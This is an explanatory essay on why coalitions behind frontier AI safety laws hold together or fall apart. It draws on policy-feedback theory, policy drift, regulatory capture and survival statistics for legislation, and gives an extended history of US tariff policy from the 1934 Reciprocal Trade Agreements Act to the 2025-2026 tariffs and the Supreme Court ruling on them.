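# Why political coalitions for frontier AI safety rules last or break up

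## What makes a law last after it passes

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws tend to identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, the revenue of the company that built them, or both. Frontier AI risk policy is the set of laws, executive orders and company commitments meant to prevent severe harm from such models, such as a model helping with a weapon that could kill large numbers of people, or operators losing control of a system. A typical rule requires a developer to publish a safety plan, test a model before release or report serious incidents.

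Nonprofit groups concerned with AI risk and many AI researchers have pushed for frontier AI safety rules, and labour unions, child-safety organisations and some state legislators have joined them on particular bills. Most of the organised opposition comes from AI developers, their investors and technology trade associations. They argue that the rules would slow innovation, give China an advantage or leave companies facing a different law in every US state. Developers have taken different positions, though. Anthropic, which develops Claude, endorsed California's frontier AI law in 2025, while OpenAI and Meta had opposed a stricter Californian bill the year before.

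A rule is durable if it stays on the books, still binds the companies it was meant to bind, and is enforced. A rule can stay on the books without meeting the other two conditions. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another financial crash, was still law three years later, but *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) reports that regulators had missed 61 per cent of the 280 deadlines that had passed for turning it into detailed rules. Congress and the courts have since repealed or cut back several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed the same year, some of them before they took effect (Scheffler, 2024).

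### Policy feedback

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics", and the study of how they do so is now called policy feedback. A law distributes money, authority, duties and information. People and organisations adjust by forming a lobby, buying a house, hiring compliance staff, or changing their minds about what the government owes them. They bring these new interests and beliefs to the next fight over the law, which therefore differs from the fight that produced it. If the adjustments increase support for the law, the feedback is self-reinforcing.

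Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorted the literature into two mechanisms by which policies shape later politics. The more familiar one works through the resources and incentives a policy provides. After the American Civil War, Congress granted pensions to Union veterans, who then organised to demand better ones. In Sweden, the government let unions administer unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join, and the unions grew strong. In both cases, the policy largely created the lobby that defended it.

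Resources also affect people who never join an organized group. Pierson borrowed the idea of lock-in from the economist Brian Arthur. It arises where a choice has high set-up costs, people get better at using it with practice, each person gains from doing what others do, and everybody tries to guess which option will win. In the American public pension system, for example, current workers have paid for current retirees since 1939, so a switch to private accounts would force one generation to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Ronald Reagan could not overcome this obstacle, but Margaret Thatcher could because Britain's earnings-related scheme was young and few people had yet based their plans on it.

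Pierson's other mechanism is interpretive. Voters know little about most policies and rely on cues, which depend partly on how a policy is designed. Drawing on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, Pierson named two conditions for a public reaction: people must notice an outcome (visibility), and they must be able to connect it to a government action and to someone they can reward or blame (traceability). A manufacturer sees at once how a tariff affects its profits, but a shopper who pays a higher price because of it rarely thinks of trade policy. Frontier AI rules do badly on both conditions because they are meant to prevent disasters, and people are unlikely to notice a disaster that didn't happen or credit anyone for preventing it.

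Patashnik and Zelizer add institutional supports to these, meaning the agencies, procedures and legal powers that a policy or its opponents can call on. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, had all three kinds of help. Congress passed it in 1965 and it was running within a year, so beneficiaries had something to lose almost immediately, and they came to regard the benefit as theirs by right. President Lyndon Johnson also dealt early with the American Medical Association, the group best placed to wreck the programme. He invited its leaders to what they thought was a press conference about Vietnam, and had them tell reporters on the spot that doctors would obey the law.

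Pierson complained in 1993 that research on feedback offered many persuasive illustrations but very little evidence of how often the effects occur. Twenty years later, Patashnik and Zelizer were still quoting a colleague's criticism that researchers picked cases in which feedback had appeared. Studies of Medicare and the old-age pension explain how a law can entrench itself, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

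### How feedback fails

Resource effects can fail because a law's benefits are too small or arrive too late. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate urban renewal money on a dozen distressed cities, to test whether intensive help could break the cycle of poverty. Its sponsors needed votes and every legislator wanted a share, so by the time Congress passed the law, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same total sum. No city received enough to make the programme worth defending, and a few years later it was absorbed into another funding stream. Under the original Social Security Act of 1935, workers began paying the tax in 1937, but retirees would have received nothing until 1942. The delay might have ended the programme if Congress had not amended the law in 1939 to start payments in 1940 and make them more generous. Such amendments need a majority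 that still wants the law to work, and the sponsors of a new law cannot count on having one.

A close vote can weaken a law by shaping how people interpret it. Inattentive citizens take a near-even split as a sign that something must be wrong with the law. Companies find the government's commitment less believable, so they put off the investments that would have given them a stake in the law. A losing party that stays angry also has the organisation to reopen the question. The Affordable Care Act passed without a Republican vote in either chamber, whereas majorities of Republicans in both chambers had voted for Social Security.

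Passing by a wide margin does not guarantee that a law will last either. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, passed overwhelmingly. Reagan had agreed to it on the condition that older people pay for it themselves, so Congress raised the general premium to cover a third of the cost and charged better-off pensioners an extra premium for the rest. The richest owed $800 more a year, which was still less than the insurance was worth. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would owe the full $800. The charge was easy to picture, and most people had not yet used the insurance. Support collapsed, even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law by large margins about a year after passing it.

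Beliefs about whether a law is still needed can change too. Congress created the Civilian Conservation Corps in 1933 to employ young men during the Depression, and let it lapse once they had other work during the war. Patashnik and Zelizer expected that as memories of the crash faded, people would argue that Dodd-Frank was no longer needed either. A frontier AI law passed because of one alarming incident could face the same argument.

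Reforms that fail for institutional reasons often do so because the original law left in place the institutions its opponents relied on. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had shielded them from competition, so no agency remained to restore the old protections. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but did not change the procedures by which Congress passes tax bills, and lobbyists used those procedures to win new loopholes. A law can also fail later if no agency is able to carry it out. Republicans in Congress refused to substantially increase the budgets of the agencies enforcing Dodd-Frank, a way of weakening a law that Patashnik and Zelizer call largely invisible to the public.

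Sponsors accepted many of these defects to get the law passed. Scheffler calls these "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", because choices that help a bill pass can make the resulting law easier to dismantle. In Model Cities, for example, diluting the programme won the votes but left no one with a reason to defend it. In AI legislation, the equivalent concession is the carve-out, an exemption, threshold or delay that frees some firms or activities from the rule.

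### Laws that create their own opponents

A policy can also undermine itself, and the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways this happens in a 2015 article. The policy may impose losses that organised groups did not foresee when they accepted it. Ambitious politicians may draw attention to the losses it causes, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Or dissatisfaction may lead experts and officials to look for alternatives, and once a credible one exists, repealing the policy no longer means going without one.

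Farmers, fuel manufacturers and environmental groups all backed the European Union's biofuels policy in its early years. As the policy's effects on land use and food prices became clearer, part of the coalition turned against it, and the EU reduced its support without ending it. In the United States, millions of people learned in 2013 that their insurers would cancel plans that fell short of the Affordable Care Act's new standards. The administration apologised and let the old plans run for another year. But the law was also gaining support among hospitals and insurers, which preferred it to the old system. A law can gain and lose support at the same time, and the balance may shift as its benefits and drawbacks appear.

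Regulation can also unite businesses against it. Pierson cites David Vogel, a historian of business lobbying, on the American environmental and safety laws of the early 1970s, which applied to many industries at once. Executives who had seen themselves as steelmakers or grocers discovered a common interest as employers, and they built or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce to pursue it. This is an argument for narrow coverage, because a rule that applies only to a few frontier developers gives most businesses no reason to oppose it, though those developers may be rich enough to fight it alone.

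### Policy drift

A law can also lose its effect even if nobody amends it. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define drift as a change in what a policy does because circumstances change and nobody updates the rules. Their plainest example is a minimum wage that isn't linked to inflation. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a fixed wage loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years. Enforcement can drift too, when the number of inspectors stays the same while the activity they inspect grows.

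The difficulty of getting anything through a legislature helps a law's opponents before it passes and should protect the law afterwards. Drift, in which changing circumstances erode the law, gives the advantage back to its opponents. Supporters then have to pass an update, while opponents can win by doing nothing. Blocking an update is also less conspicuous than repealing a law. Legislators who foresee the problem write in automatic adjustments, such as indexing a benefit to inflation.

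A law that sets a fixed threshold for frontier AI is likely to drift, because the technology changes quickly. Suppose the law covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation. If developers learn to reach the same capability with less, dangerous models will fall below the threshold. If computation becomes cheap, the law may instead cover small companies that legislators never meant to regulate, and those companies will organise against it. Galvin and Hacker's cases include drift in both directions. One remedy is for the legislature to delegate revision of the threshold to an agency, but then the law's effect depends on who runs the agency.

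Drift also strains coalitions. According to Galvin and Hacker, the groups that formed around the original law must find new sources of money and members or decline. New groups form to represent people the outdated law now fails, and the two sets often quarrel over turf and strategy. Because the old law is still in force and an update is blocked, both look for ways around it in state legislatures, agencies or the courts. These workarounds are second-best and create complications, which sometimes grow so troublesome that the firms that gained from the stalemate would rather negotiate a new law.

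### Who turns up to defend a rule

Whether a law lasts depends in large part on how easily its supporters and opponents can organise. Suppose an AI safety rule costs five developers $100 million each and gives 200 million people a benefit worth $5 each. The benefits total $1 billion and the costs $500 million, so the country gains $500 million overall. Suppose also that a campaign strong enough to defeat the rule would cost $30 million. Any one of the firms could profitably fund it alone, and if all five shared the cost, each would spend $6 million to save $100 million. The public could match that sum with 15 cents per person, but collecting each contribution would cost more than 15 cents, and anyone who didn't pay would still get the $5 if enough others did. The economist Mancur Olson set out this logic in 1965. It explains why a rule with diffuse benefits and concentrated costs can be good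 for almost everyone and still have few active defenders.

Patashnik said on a Niskanen Center podcast that legislators can spot a warning sign in advance when a law's benefits are spread thinly and its short-term losses are large for each of those who bear them. The imbalance tends to worsen after enactment, as public enthusiasm wanes and the firms prepare for the next fight over the law. Firms may not seek outright repeal. By 2013, the banks appeared to want a diluted Dodd-Frank that was loose enough to permit their most profitable risks but strict enough to give them political cover.

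The $5 figure may understate the public's stake in AI rules. A person who believes a frontier model could kill them has far more than $5 at stake, and enough people who believe this can frighten legislators. But the belief is about a future probability, while developers can see their compliance costs in a budget.

Some reforms of this type have lasted, including airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that the scattered beneficiaries rarely defend them. Such reforms survive because they shift institutions in the public's favour or create businesses that make money from the policy. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a study of cases from farm subsidies to emissions trading, adds that lasting reforms break up the old set of agencies and interests and often rely on market forces to complete the change. After airlines were deregulated in 1978, those that could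 not compete merged or failed, and the survivors had rebuilt themselves around the new rules. For frontier AI, companies paid to test or audit models could come to defend the rules in the same way. So could developers that have already paid to comply and would resent a rival being let off.

### Capture, and bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. The state can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do for itself, such as keeping new competitors out of the market. On this theory, a regulation may last for decades because it has stopped serving the public and now serves the industry. According to Pierson, this can happen when regulators come to depend on information and skilled staff that only the industry has, and the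 industry turns that dependence into influence. Frontier AI developers know much more about their own models than any government does.

"Capture" has since become a loose term of abuse for any rule that suits a company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), proposed a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it. Small AI developers would welcome an exemption for themselves, but that alone would not prove capture, because the exemption might be good policy or legislators might have thought of it themselves. Few accusations of capture, in studies of AI policy or elsewhere, meet all these conditions.

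Companies and campaigners can also want the same rule for different reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after supporters of laws in parts of the American South that ban Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because the legal shops were shut. The Baptists supplied a public justification that the bootleggers could not, so politicians could side with both groups while mentioning only the Baptists.

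Such an alliance eases the organising problem because it adds a party with concentrated gains to a cause whose gains are diffuse. The commercial partner also keeps monitoring the details of the rule after the moral campaigners have moved on. The weakness is that the two agree on the rule but not on its purpose. The commercial partner will favour whichever version burdens its competitors most, and has no reason to stay once that advantage is gone. A rule that enriches a company can also serve the public, in which case it would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Even so, a safety campaigner who accepts help from a large developer can expect opponents to invoke Yandle's phrase, "bootleggers and Baptists".

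### How often laws survive

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and terminations, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. For years, many scholars had assumed that programmes were more or less immortal, a possibility Herbert Kaufman raised about government organisations in the title of a 1976 book.

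In a summary for the Niskanen Center, Patashnik reports that in each of its first ten years a programme has about a 1 per cent chance of outright termination, and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of either ending or changing into something else. Compounded over the decade, these rates mean that nearly 10 per cent of programmes are terminated, and 34 to 40 per cent end or change form. About 15 per cent are terminated within 20 years. A constant annual risk of 1 per cent would have ended 18 per cent by then, so the figures fit the research finding that the risk slowly declines after a programme's first decade.

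The risk also depends on elections. Programmes were more likely to be terminated when the party make-up of Congress differed from that of the Congress that had created them, and terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration. All these figures concern spending programmes, whose recipients notice when the money stops. Safety rules seldom have such recipients, so their risk may well be higher, but this research doesn't establish whether it is.

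Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that the more legislators voted against a significant US statute, the more likely a later Congress was to amend it. Laws passed while one party held both Congress and the presidency were more likely to keep their original form. Because some amendments strengthen a law, this measures stability and only loosely measures success. Patashnik also cites Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's finding that a law passed with only the majority party's votes is more likely to be repealed than one with equal support from both parties. Single-party control thus seems to both help and hurt a law's chances of lasting. A party governing alone can write a coherent law with fewer concessions, but it leaves the opposition with no stake in the result.

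None of these studies can show what would have happened if a law had failed. The laws that last may just be popular ones that would have passed eventually anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff addressed this problem by comparing policies that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. He traced more than 800 policies that had gone to a referendum in US states since 1900 and had come within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Measures that get 50.5 per cent of the vote should on average be much like those that get 49.5 per cent, so a later difference between the two groups is probably an effect of passage.

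A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies became law in the first years or decades after the vote, but few did after that. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums abroad showed a similar pattern, although in Congress defeated proposals often came back in a weaker form.

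### Fading attention or lasting support

Freitas-Groff's explanation fits poorly with the theory of feedback. He found no evidence that people changed their minds once a policy was in place, or that policies built up their own support. A decline in attention fitted the data best. A referendum takes place when interest in its subject is unusually high. Interest then falls back to normal, and the result stands because hardly anyone is still trying to change it. Policies that had drawn more news coverage before the campaign, or that directly affected more people, persisted less. He describes this difference as real but not dramatic.

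A law may last because people have come to depend on it (feedback) or because they have stopped paying attention to it, and the two are hard to tell apart. Pierson noted that lock-in tends to take an issue out of politics, so a lack of conflict over an old law could be a sign of either. Failed referendums offer some evidence, because a policy that never took effect cannot have created beneficiaries or sunk costs of its own. Even so, around 60 per cent of the policies that narrowly failed were still not law a century later. Defenders of feedback could answer that the existing arrangement had beneficiaries too. Still, if fading attention were the main cause, one would expect both passed and rejected policies to stay that way. Feedback may well explain the survival of Medicare and the old-age pension, which pay large sums to people who vote, without explaining that of the ordinary state law.

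Frontier AI laws are poorly placed to last on either account. Public attention is unlikely to move on, because the technology keeps improving and giving people new reasons to argue about it. Rules whose benefits are diffuse and invisible also create few supporters. Freitas-Groff measures persistence as the gap between how often policies that passed and policies that failed are in force later. This gap is smaller on prominent subjects, and it can shrink either because laws are repealed or because defeated proposals later pass. A defeat over AI legislation is therefore probably less final than one over something obscure, which is some consolation for advocates. Less prominent parts of an AI law, such as a reporting format or an agency's budget, can drop out of the news within a week. That protects them from changes in the public's mood, but not from trade associations that monitor appropriations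 bills.

Close referendums are a limited guide to the regulation of a fast-changing industry. Freitas-Groff recorded whether a policy, or some version of it, was in force, so a rule would count as a success even if the industry had outgrown it or its agency had stopped enforcing it. His sample has too few policies of any one type to show whether technology regulation differs from tax or land-use policy in how long it lasts. Most ballot measures also set a rule directly, whereas an AI statute may leave its most important terms for an agency to write later. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies survive politically for so long that many may be more likely to become technically obsolete than to be repealed. Frontier AI rules could become obsolete very early, because a new generation of models can arrive before a law's first deadline.

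## US trade policy from the 1934 tariff law to the tariffs of 2025

A tariff, or tax on imports, protects particular domestic firms and costs each shopper only a little, so low tariffs have diffuse benefits and concentrated costs. American tariffs still fell for most of the eight decades after 1934. The coalition behind lower tariffs began to divide in the 1960s. In 2025, President Donald Trump reversed the policy without a vote in Congress, using powers he said earlier Congresses had given the presidency.

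### Tariffs before 1934

Congress used to set tariffs itself, product by product, which encouraged members to trade votes, a practice political scientists call logrolling. Suppose a country has ten districts, each with one industry that wants a tariff. Each tariff earns its industry $10 million and costs consumers $15 million, spread evenly over the ten districts. A legislator who wins the local tariff brings the district $10 million and costs it only $1.5 million. But if all ten tariffs pass, every district gains $10 million, pays $15 million and ends up $5 million worse off. A legislator who votes against the other nine tariffs can expect their sponsors to remove the local one.

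The standard example is the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. The Senate alone made 1,253 amendments to the House bill, and Congress changed the duties on more than 20,000 items, according to Hiscox's *The Magic Bullet* (1999). Schattschneider, whose remark about policies and politics comes from a book on this law, blamed logrolling for its shape. Researchers have argued about this ever since. Reviewing the dispute, Dye and Sicotte describe two studies that found party membership was the main influence on the votes, and a 1996 study by the economists Douglas Irwin and Randall Kroszner that found local economic interests and vote trading also influenced them. The bill passed the Senate by only 49 to 47, and pure logrolling should have produced a more nearly unanimous vote. Perhaps the Republican majority decided that tariffs would be high, and members then traded votes over which products to protect.

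Changes in party control also made tariff laws short-lived. Republicans drew much of their support from industrial areas that competed with imports, and Democrats from farming areas that exported cotton and grain. Democrats cut tariffs in 1894, and Republicans raised them again in 1897. Democrats cut them again in 1913, and that law lasted until 1922.

### The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act

Democrats won the presidency and large majorities in Congress in 1932. Cordell Hull, the new secretary of state and a lifelong free trader, accepted that Congress would not cut tariffs unilaterally during a depression. He proposed bilateral deals instead, and in 1934 Congress passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act. It let the president change American duties by up to 50 per cent in exchange for concessions from a foreign government. The new rates took effect by presidential proclamation, so Congress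 no longer voted on each agreement. But the authority expired after three years, so Congress had to decide regularly whether to renew it.

By 1939 the government had concluded 22 agreements. Congress kept renewing the authority after the Second World War, and presidents of both parties used it in the negotiating rounds of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the multilateral treaty of 1947.

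Rising prices caused much of the fall in tariffs that is credited to the Act. In the 1940s about two-thirds of dutiable imports carried a fixed duty per unit. A duty of 50 cents on a $1 product is a tariff of 50 per cent. Import prices rose by 81 per cent between 1945 and 1955, and on a product costing $1.81 the same duty is a tariff of only 28 per cent. Hiscox cites Irwin's calculation that price rises account for more than three-quarters of the fall in the average tariff between 1934 and 1967. In this case, policy drift favoured free traders.

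### Why the Act lasted

Of the 225 House members who voted on both Smoot-Hawley and the 1934 Act, only nine moved towards freer trade. This contradicts a popular account in which members of Congress learned from Smoot-Hawley that logrolling left them all worse off, and so handed tariffs to a president who answered to the whole country. Democrats also did not think presidents were naturally inclined to cut tariffs. In the 1920s President Warren Harding had filled the Tariff Commission, an expert body that recommended changes in duties, with protectionists. In 1932 congressional Democrats voted to take the power to act on its findings away from the president, but Herbert Hoover vetoed the bill. Two years later, with Franklin Roosevelt in office, they gave the president far more power.

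*The Institutional Roots of American Trade Policy* (Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast, 1997) attributes the Act's success to reciprocity. In its model, legislators differ over how high tariffs should be, and a bill needs the support of the median member, whose preferred tariff is in the middle. Suppose the existing tariff is 50 per cent, the median member wants 40, and the Democratic leaders want 20. If the member judges a bill only by how close its tariff is to 40, the lowest tariff the leaders can get is 30. If the bill also opens a foreign market to local exporters, the member will accept a tariff below 30.

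Reciprocity also gave exporters a reason to lobby. An exporter gains little from a general cut in American tariffs, but may find it worthwhile to lobby for a deal that lowers a particular foreign tariff. This is a theory of self-reinforcing policy feedback, in which growing trade gives exporters more political weight and firms hurt by imports less, so each round of cuts makes the next easier. As evidence, the three political scientists showed that House members from districts more dependent on exports were more likely to support freer trade in 1953 and 1962.

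Republicans had promised to repeal the 1934 Act, and it became secure only when more of them came to support it. In the Senate, 7 of 37 Republicans supported the Act in 1934, and 15 of 36 supported its extension in 1945. In *Interests, Institutions, and Ideology in the Republican Conversion to Trade Liberalization, 1934-1945*, Irwin and Kroszner (1997) found little evidence that Republicans' ideology had changed. Republicans had become more responsive to export interests, possibly because of the Act itself.

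Hiscox thought the institutional explanations gave the 1934 law too much credit. Republicans won back Congress in 1946 and could have ended the programme, but the war had left factories in Europe and Asia in ruins, so American manufacturers had little foreign competition and plenty of foreign customers. Even the textile industry, traditionally protectionist, enjoyed an export boom. Republicans also began to win more seats in the South and West, where exporters were strong, while Democrats gained in northern industrial cities. Hiscox measured how much of each state's income came from its leading export and import-competing industries. The parties' constituencies had once differed sharply on this measure, but the difference had almost disappeared by about the 1930s.

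Hiscox's compilation of votes also shows what happened later. The percentages below include absent members whose positions were recorded.

| Year | Measure | House Democrats for freer trade | House Republicans for freer trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Smoot-Hawley (a vote against counts as support for freer trade) | 90% | 11% |
| 1934 | Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act | 96% | 3% |
| 1943 | Two-year extension | 95% | 74% |
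| 1945 | Three-year extension | 94% | 19% |
| 1955 | Three-year extension | 83% | 59% |
| 1962 | Trade Expansion Act | 86% | 48% |
| 1974 | Trade Reform Act | 48% | 90% |
| 1993 | North American Free Trade Agreement | 40% | 75% |

Democrats moved away from freer trade, whereas both parties should have moved towards it if trade steadily created supporters and eliminated opponents. Industries that competed with imports also survived. They fought for exceptions and often won them, and import-competing production accounted for a larger share of income in both parties' constituencies after 1945.

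These accounts overlap. Hiscox accepted that reciprocity could only have helped the Democrats, and called it a "one-way bet". Irwin and Kroszner accepted that economic interests mattered alongside the institution. They disagree over whether the Act would have survived without the war. Voting records cannot settle this, because the export boom and the Act's effects came at the same time. Gradual growth in export interests does not explain the Republicans' large swings in 1943 and 1945 very well. The further round of deep cuts authorised by the 1945 bill may partly explain them. At the least, the Act needed luck to survive its first change of majority.

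### What supporters received in return

Governments won support for lower tariffs by allowing exceptions from the beginning. Congress authorised import quotas on sugar, wheat, dairy products and other farm goods in the same year as the Act, and by 1939 quotas covered a quarter of dutiable imports. In 1947 the Truman administration insisted on an escape clause, which let a government suspend a concession that seriously injured a domestic industry. In 1948 Republicans added a "peril point" rule against tariff cuts deep enough to threaten such injury.

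Textiles received the longest-lasting carve-out. John F. Kennedy needed southern votes for the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, and his administration helped secure its passage by negotiating international limits on cotton textile exports in 1961 and 1962. Governments presented the limits as temporary but extended them to wool and synthetic fibres in 1974, under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, and did not remove the last quotas until 2005. The economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott estimated that American tariffs and quotas on textiles and clothing cost consumers about $24 billion in 1990.

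According to Hiscox, textile and steel unions led the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, to withdraw its lukewarm support from the coalition for freer trade as imports rose in the 1960s.

Unions had also been promised help for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and the 1962 law created Trade Adjustment Assistance to give those workers income support and retraining. Its eligibility test was so strict that no worker received anything until 1969, by which time the unions were turning against freer trade. Congress loosened the test in 1974. Spending rose to roughly $1.6 billion in 1980, when large numbers of laid-off car workers qualified, and Congress cut the programme back the following year. The programme was flawed as a side payment because the unions gave their support at the outset, while the government could decide later how much to spend in return.

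The fast-track procedure of 1974 was a concession to Congress. The president consulted Congress during trade talks, and Congress then voted yes or no on the agreement by a deadline, without amendments. By the late 1960s, tariffs had ceased to be the main obstacle to trade, and negotiators had begun to bargain over matters such as customs valuation and product standards. Such agreements require changes to domestic law, which a president cannot make by proclamation. Congress had declined to carry out parts of a 1967 deal, and foreign governments had little reason to make concessions if Congress might rewrite the result.

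Major agreements now needed a separate vote in Congress, which ended the main advantage of the 1934 procedure. Opponents could organise around each of these votes and each renewal of fast track. Fast-track authority ran without a long break until 1994, and Congress revived it from 2002 to 2007 and from 2015 to 2021.

### The split over NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement, or NAFTA, removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Unions feared that employers would move factories to Mexico, where wages were much lower. Environmental groups worried about weak enforcement of pollution laws there and about challenges to American standards. President Bill Clinton, a Democrat who had inherited the agreement from a Republican, negotiated side agreements on labour and the environment to win over both groups.

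The environmental side agreement divided the environmental groups it was meant to win over. The National Wildlife Federation, the World Wildlife Fund and the Environmental Defense Fund supported NAFTA, while the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth opposed it. The AFL-CIO also remained opposed. In 1993, House Democrats voted 156 to 102 against NAFTA even though President Clinton, a fellow Democrat, supported it. It passed because Republicans voted 132 to 43 in favor.

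Clinton's fast-track authority to negotiate new agreements lapsed the following year. In 1998, House Democrats voted 171 to 29 against renewing it. The concessions had won a majority for one agreement without building a lasting coalition, and the policy now depended on Republicans.

Competition from China then put pressure on that support too. Chinese exports to the United States grew rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In a 2020 study, the economists David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi compared American areas whose industries were more and less exposed to this competition. The more exposed areas became relatively more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and shifted towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections. Conservative Republicans gained in areas where most residents were white, and liberal Democrats gained in areas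 where most belonged to ethnic minorities. Both gained at the expense of moderate Democrats, who had supplied many of their party's votes for trade agreements. The study measures differences between areas, so it does not show that trade decided any national election.

Better compensation might have reduced the reaction. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found in 2011 that job losses caused by foreign competition reduced a sitting president's vote more than other job losses did. Between 2000 and 2004, the effect was smaller in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Approval was not random, so places that obtained more aid may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding suggests the aid could soften opposition when people received it.

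In June 2015 House Republican leaders linked a renewal of fast track to an extension of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the aid programme for workers. Most House Democrats supported the aid but voted against it to stop fast track. The leaders then separated the two measures, and Congress eventually passed both. Fast track lapsed again in July 2021, and a year later the government stopped accepting new groups of workers into the aid programme.

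### Tariffs under delegated powers

In his first term, Trump used delegated powers to impose large tariffs on China, and Joe Biden kept most of them. Early in his second term, Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act allows a president to "regulate" imports during an emergency, but no president had used it to impose a tariff. Trump set a duty of at least 10 per cent on goods from nearly every country, and much higher rates on some. In April 2025, the new duty on Chinese goods rose within days from 34 to 84 and then to 125 per cent. Existing trade agreements gave no exemption from these duties.

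Seven small businesses and 12 states sued. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, they won in the lower courts, but those courts put their rulings on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect during the appeal. On 20 February, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the 1977 law does not authorise any tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress has always delegated its tariff powers explicitly and with limits, and that the 1977 law never mentions tariffs or duties. Three of the six, including Roberts, relied on the principle that a president needs clear authorisation for a power of such economic importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

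In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that the president could impose most of the same tariffs under other laws. The administration began doing so within days. The table combines the limits the Supreme Court described with the record York and Durante keep at the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes.

| Power | Main limits | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
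| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | 15% maximum, 150 days | 10% on nearly all trading partners, February to July 2026 |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | Investigation and consultation | 10% or 12.5% on 60 trading partners over forced labour; 25% on some Brazilian goods |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Investigation and finding of a threat to national security | Up to 50% on steel, aluminium and copper; 25% on cars; other products |
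| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | 50% maximum | 50% on some Canadian goods, scheduled for August 2026 |

The Section 122 tariff could last beyond 150 days only if Congress extended it. Wiseman judged an extension unlikely with an election approaching and voters unhappy about the cost of living (*Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, 2026). Importers challenged the tariff, but in June an appeals court let the government keep collecting it while the case continued (ABC News, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*, 2026). The tariff expired on 24 July, and the forced-labour tariffs took effect the same day. ABC News asked in a headline whether these were a crackdown on forced labour or a way around Congress (*A forced-labor crackdown or an end-run around Congress*, 2026).

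Republicans lost ground in the November elections, and voters were dissatisfied with the economy. The administration nevertheless announced further tariffs on China, the European Union, Taiwan and others on 25 November, citing overproduction that disadvantaged American firms (Scripps News, *US to hike tariffs on China, EU, Brazil and others*, 2026). Rainey's *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (2026) had reported the day before that the plan covered 16 trading partners and again relied on Section 301.

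For importers planning ahead, the ruling changed the legal basis of the tariffs much more than their level. York and Durante estimate that the average tariff was 1.5 per cent in 2022 and 14.9 per cent just before the ruling. It fell to 10.8 per cent under the temporary tariff and stood at 11.7 per cent in September 2026. York expected the November tariffs to raise it back above 14 per cent. The ruling did help importers who had paid the emergency tariffs. From May the government refunded more in duties than it collected. Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reported, however, that the government also argued in court that the order to repay every importer was unlawful.

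### What delegation can protect

Most of the replacement tariffs rest on laws that Congress passed to make trade freer. The 1974 Act that created fast track also contains Sections 122 and 301, and the 1962 Act that created worker aid contains Section 232. Such clauses partly served to reassure industries that feared imports, which helped the bills pass, but they also gave a later president the means to reverse the policy. This is an extreme form of the trade-off Scheffler described between passing a law and entrenching it. Section 338 comes from the older Smoot-Hawley Act.

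Delegating tariff powers to the president had seemed to protect low tariffs because presidents from Roosevelt to Barack Obama generally wanted them. Many scholars attributed this preference to the office itself, reasoning that a president elected by the whole country resists narrow interests better than Congress does. *The Illusion of the Free Trade Constitution* (Nzelibe 2016) disputed that reasoning before Trump took office. Hiscox had also warned in 1999 that a different alignment of interests could reverse the policy, though he imagined a Democratic Congress doing so by taking back its powers. Instead, a Republican president reversed it without needing a vote in Congress.

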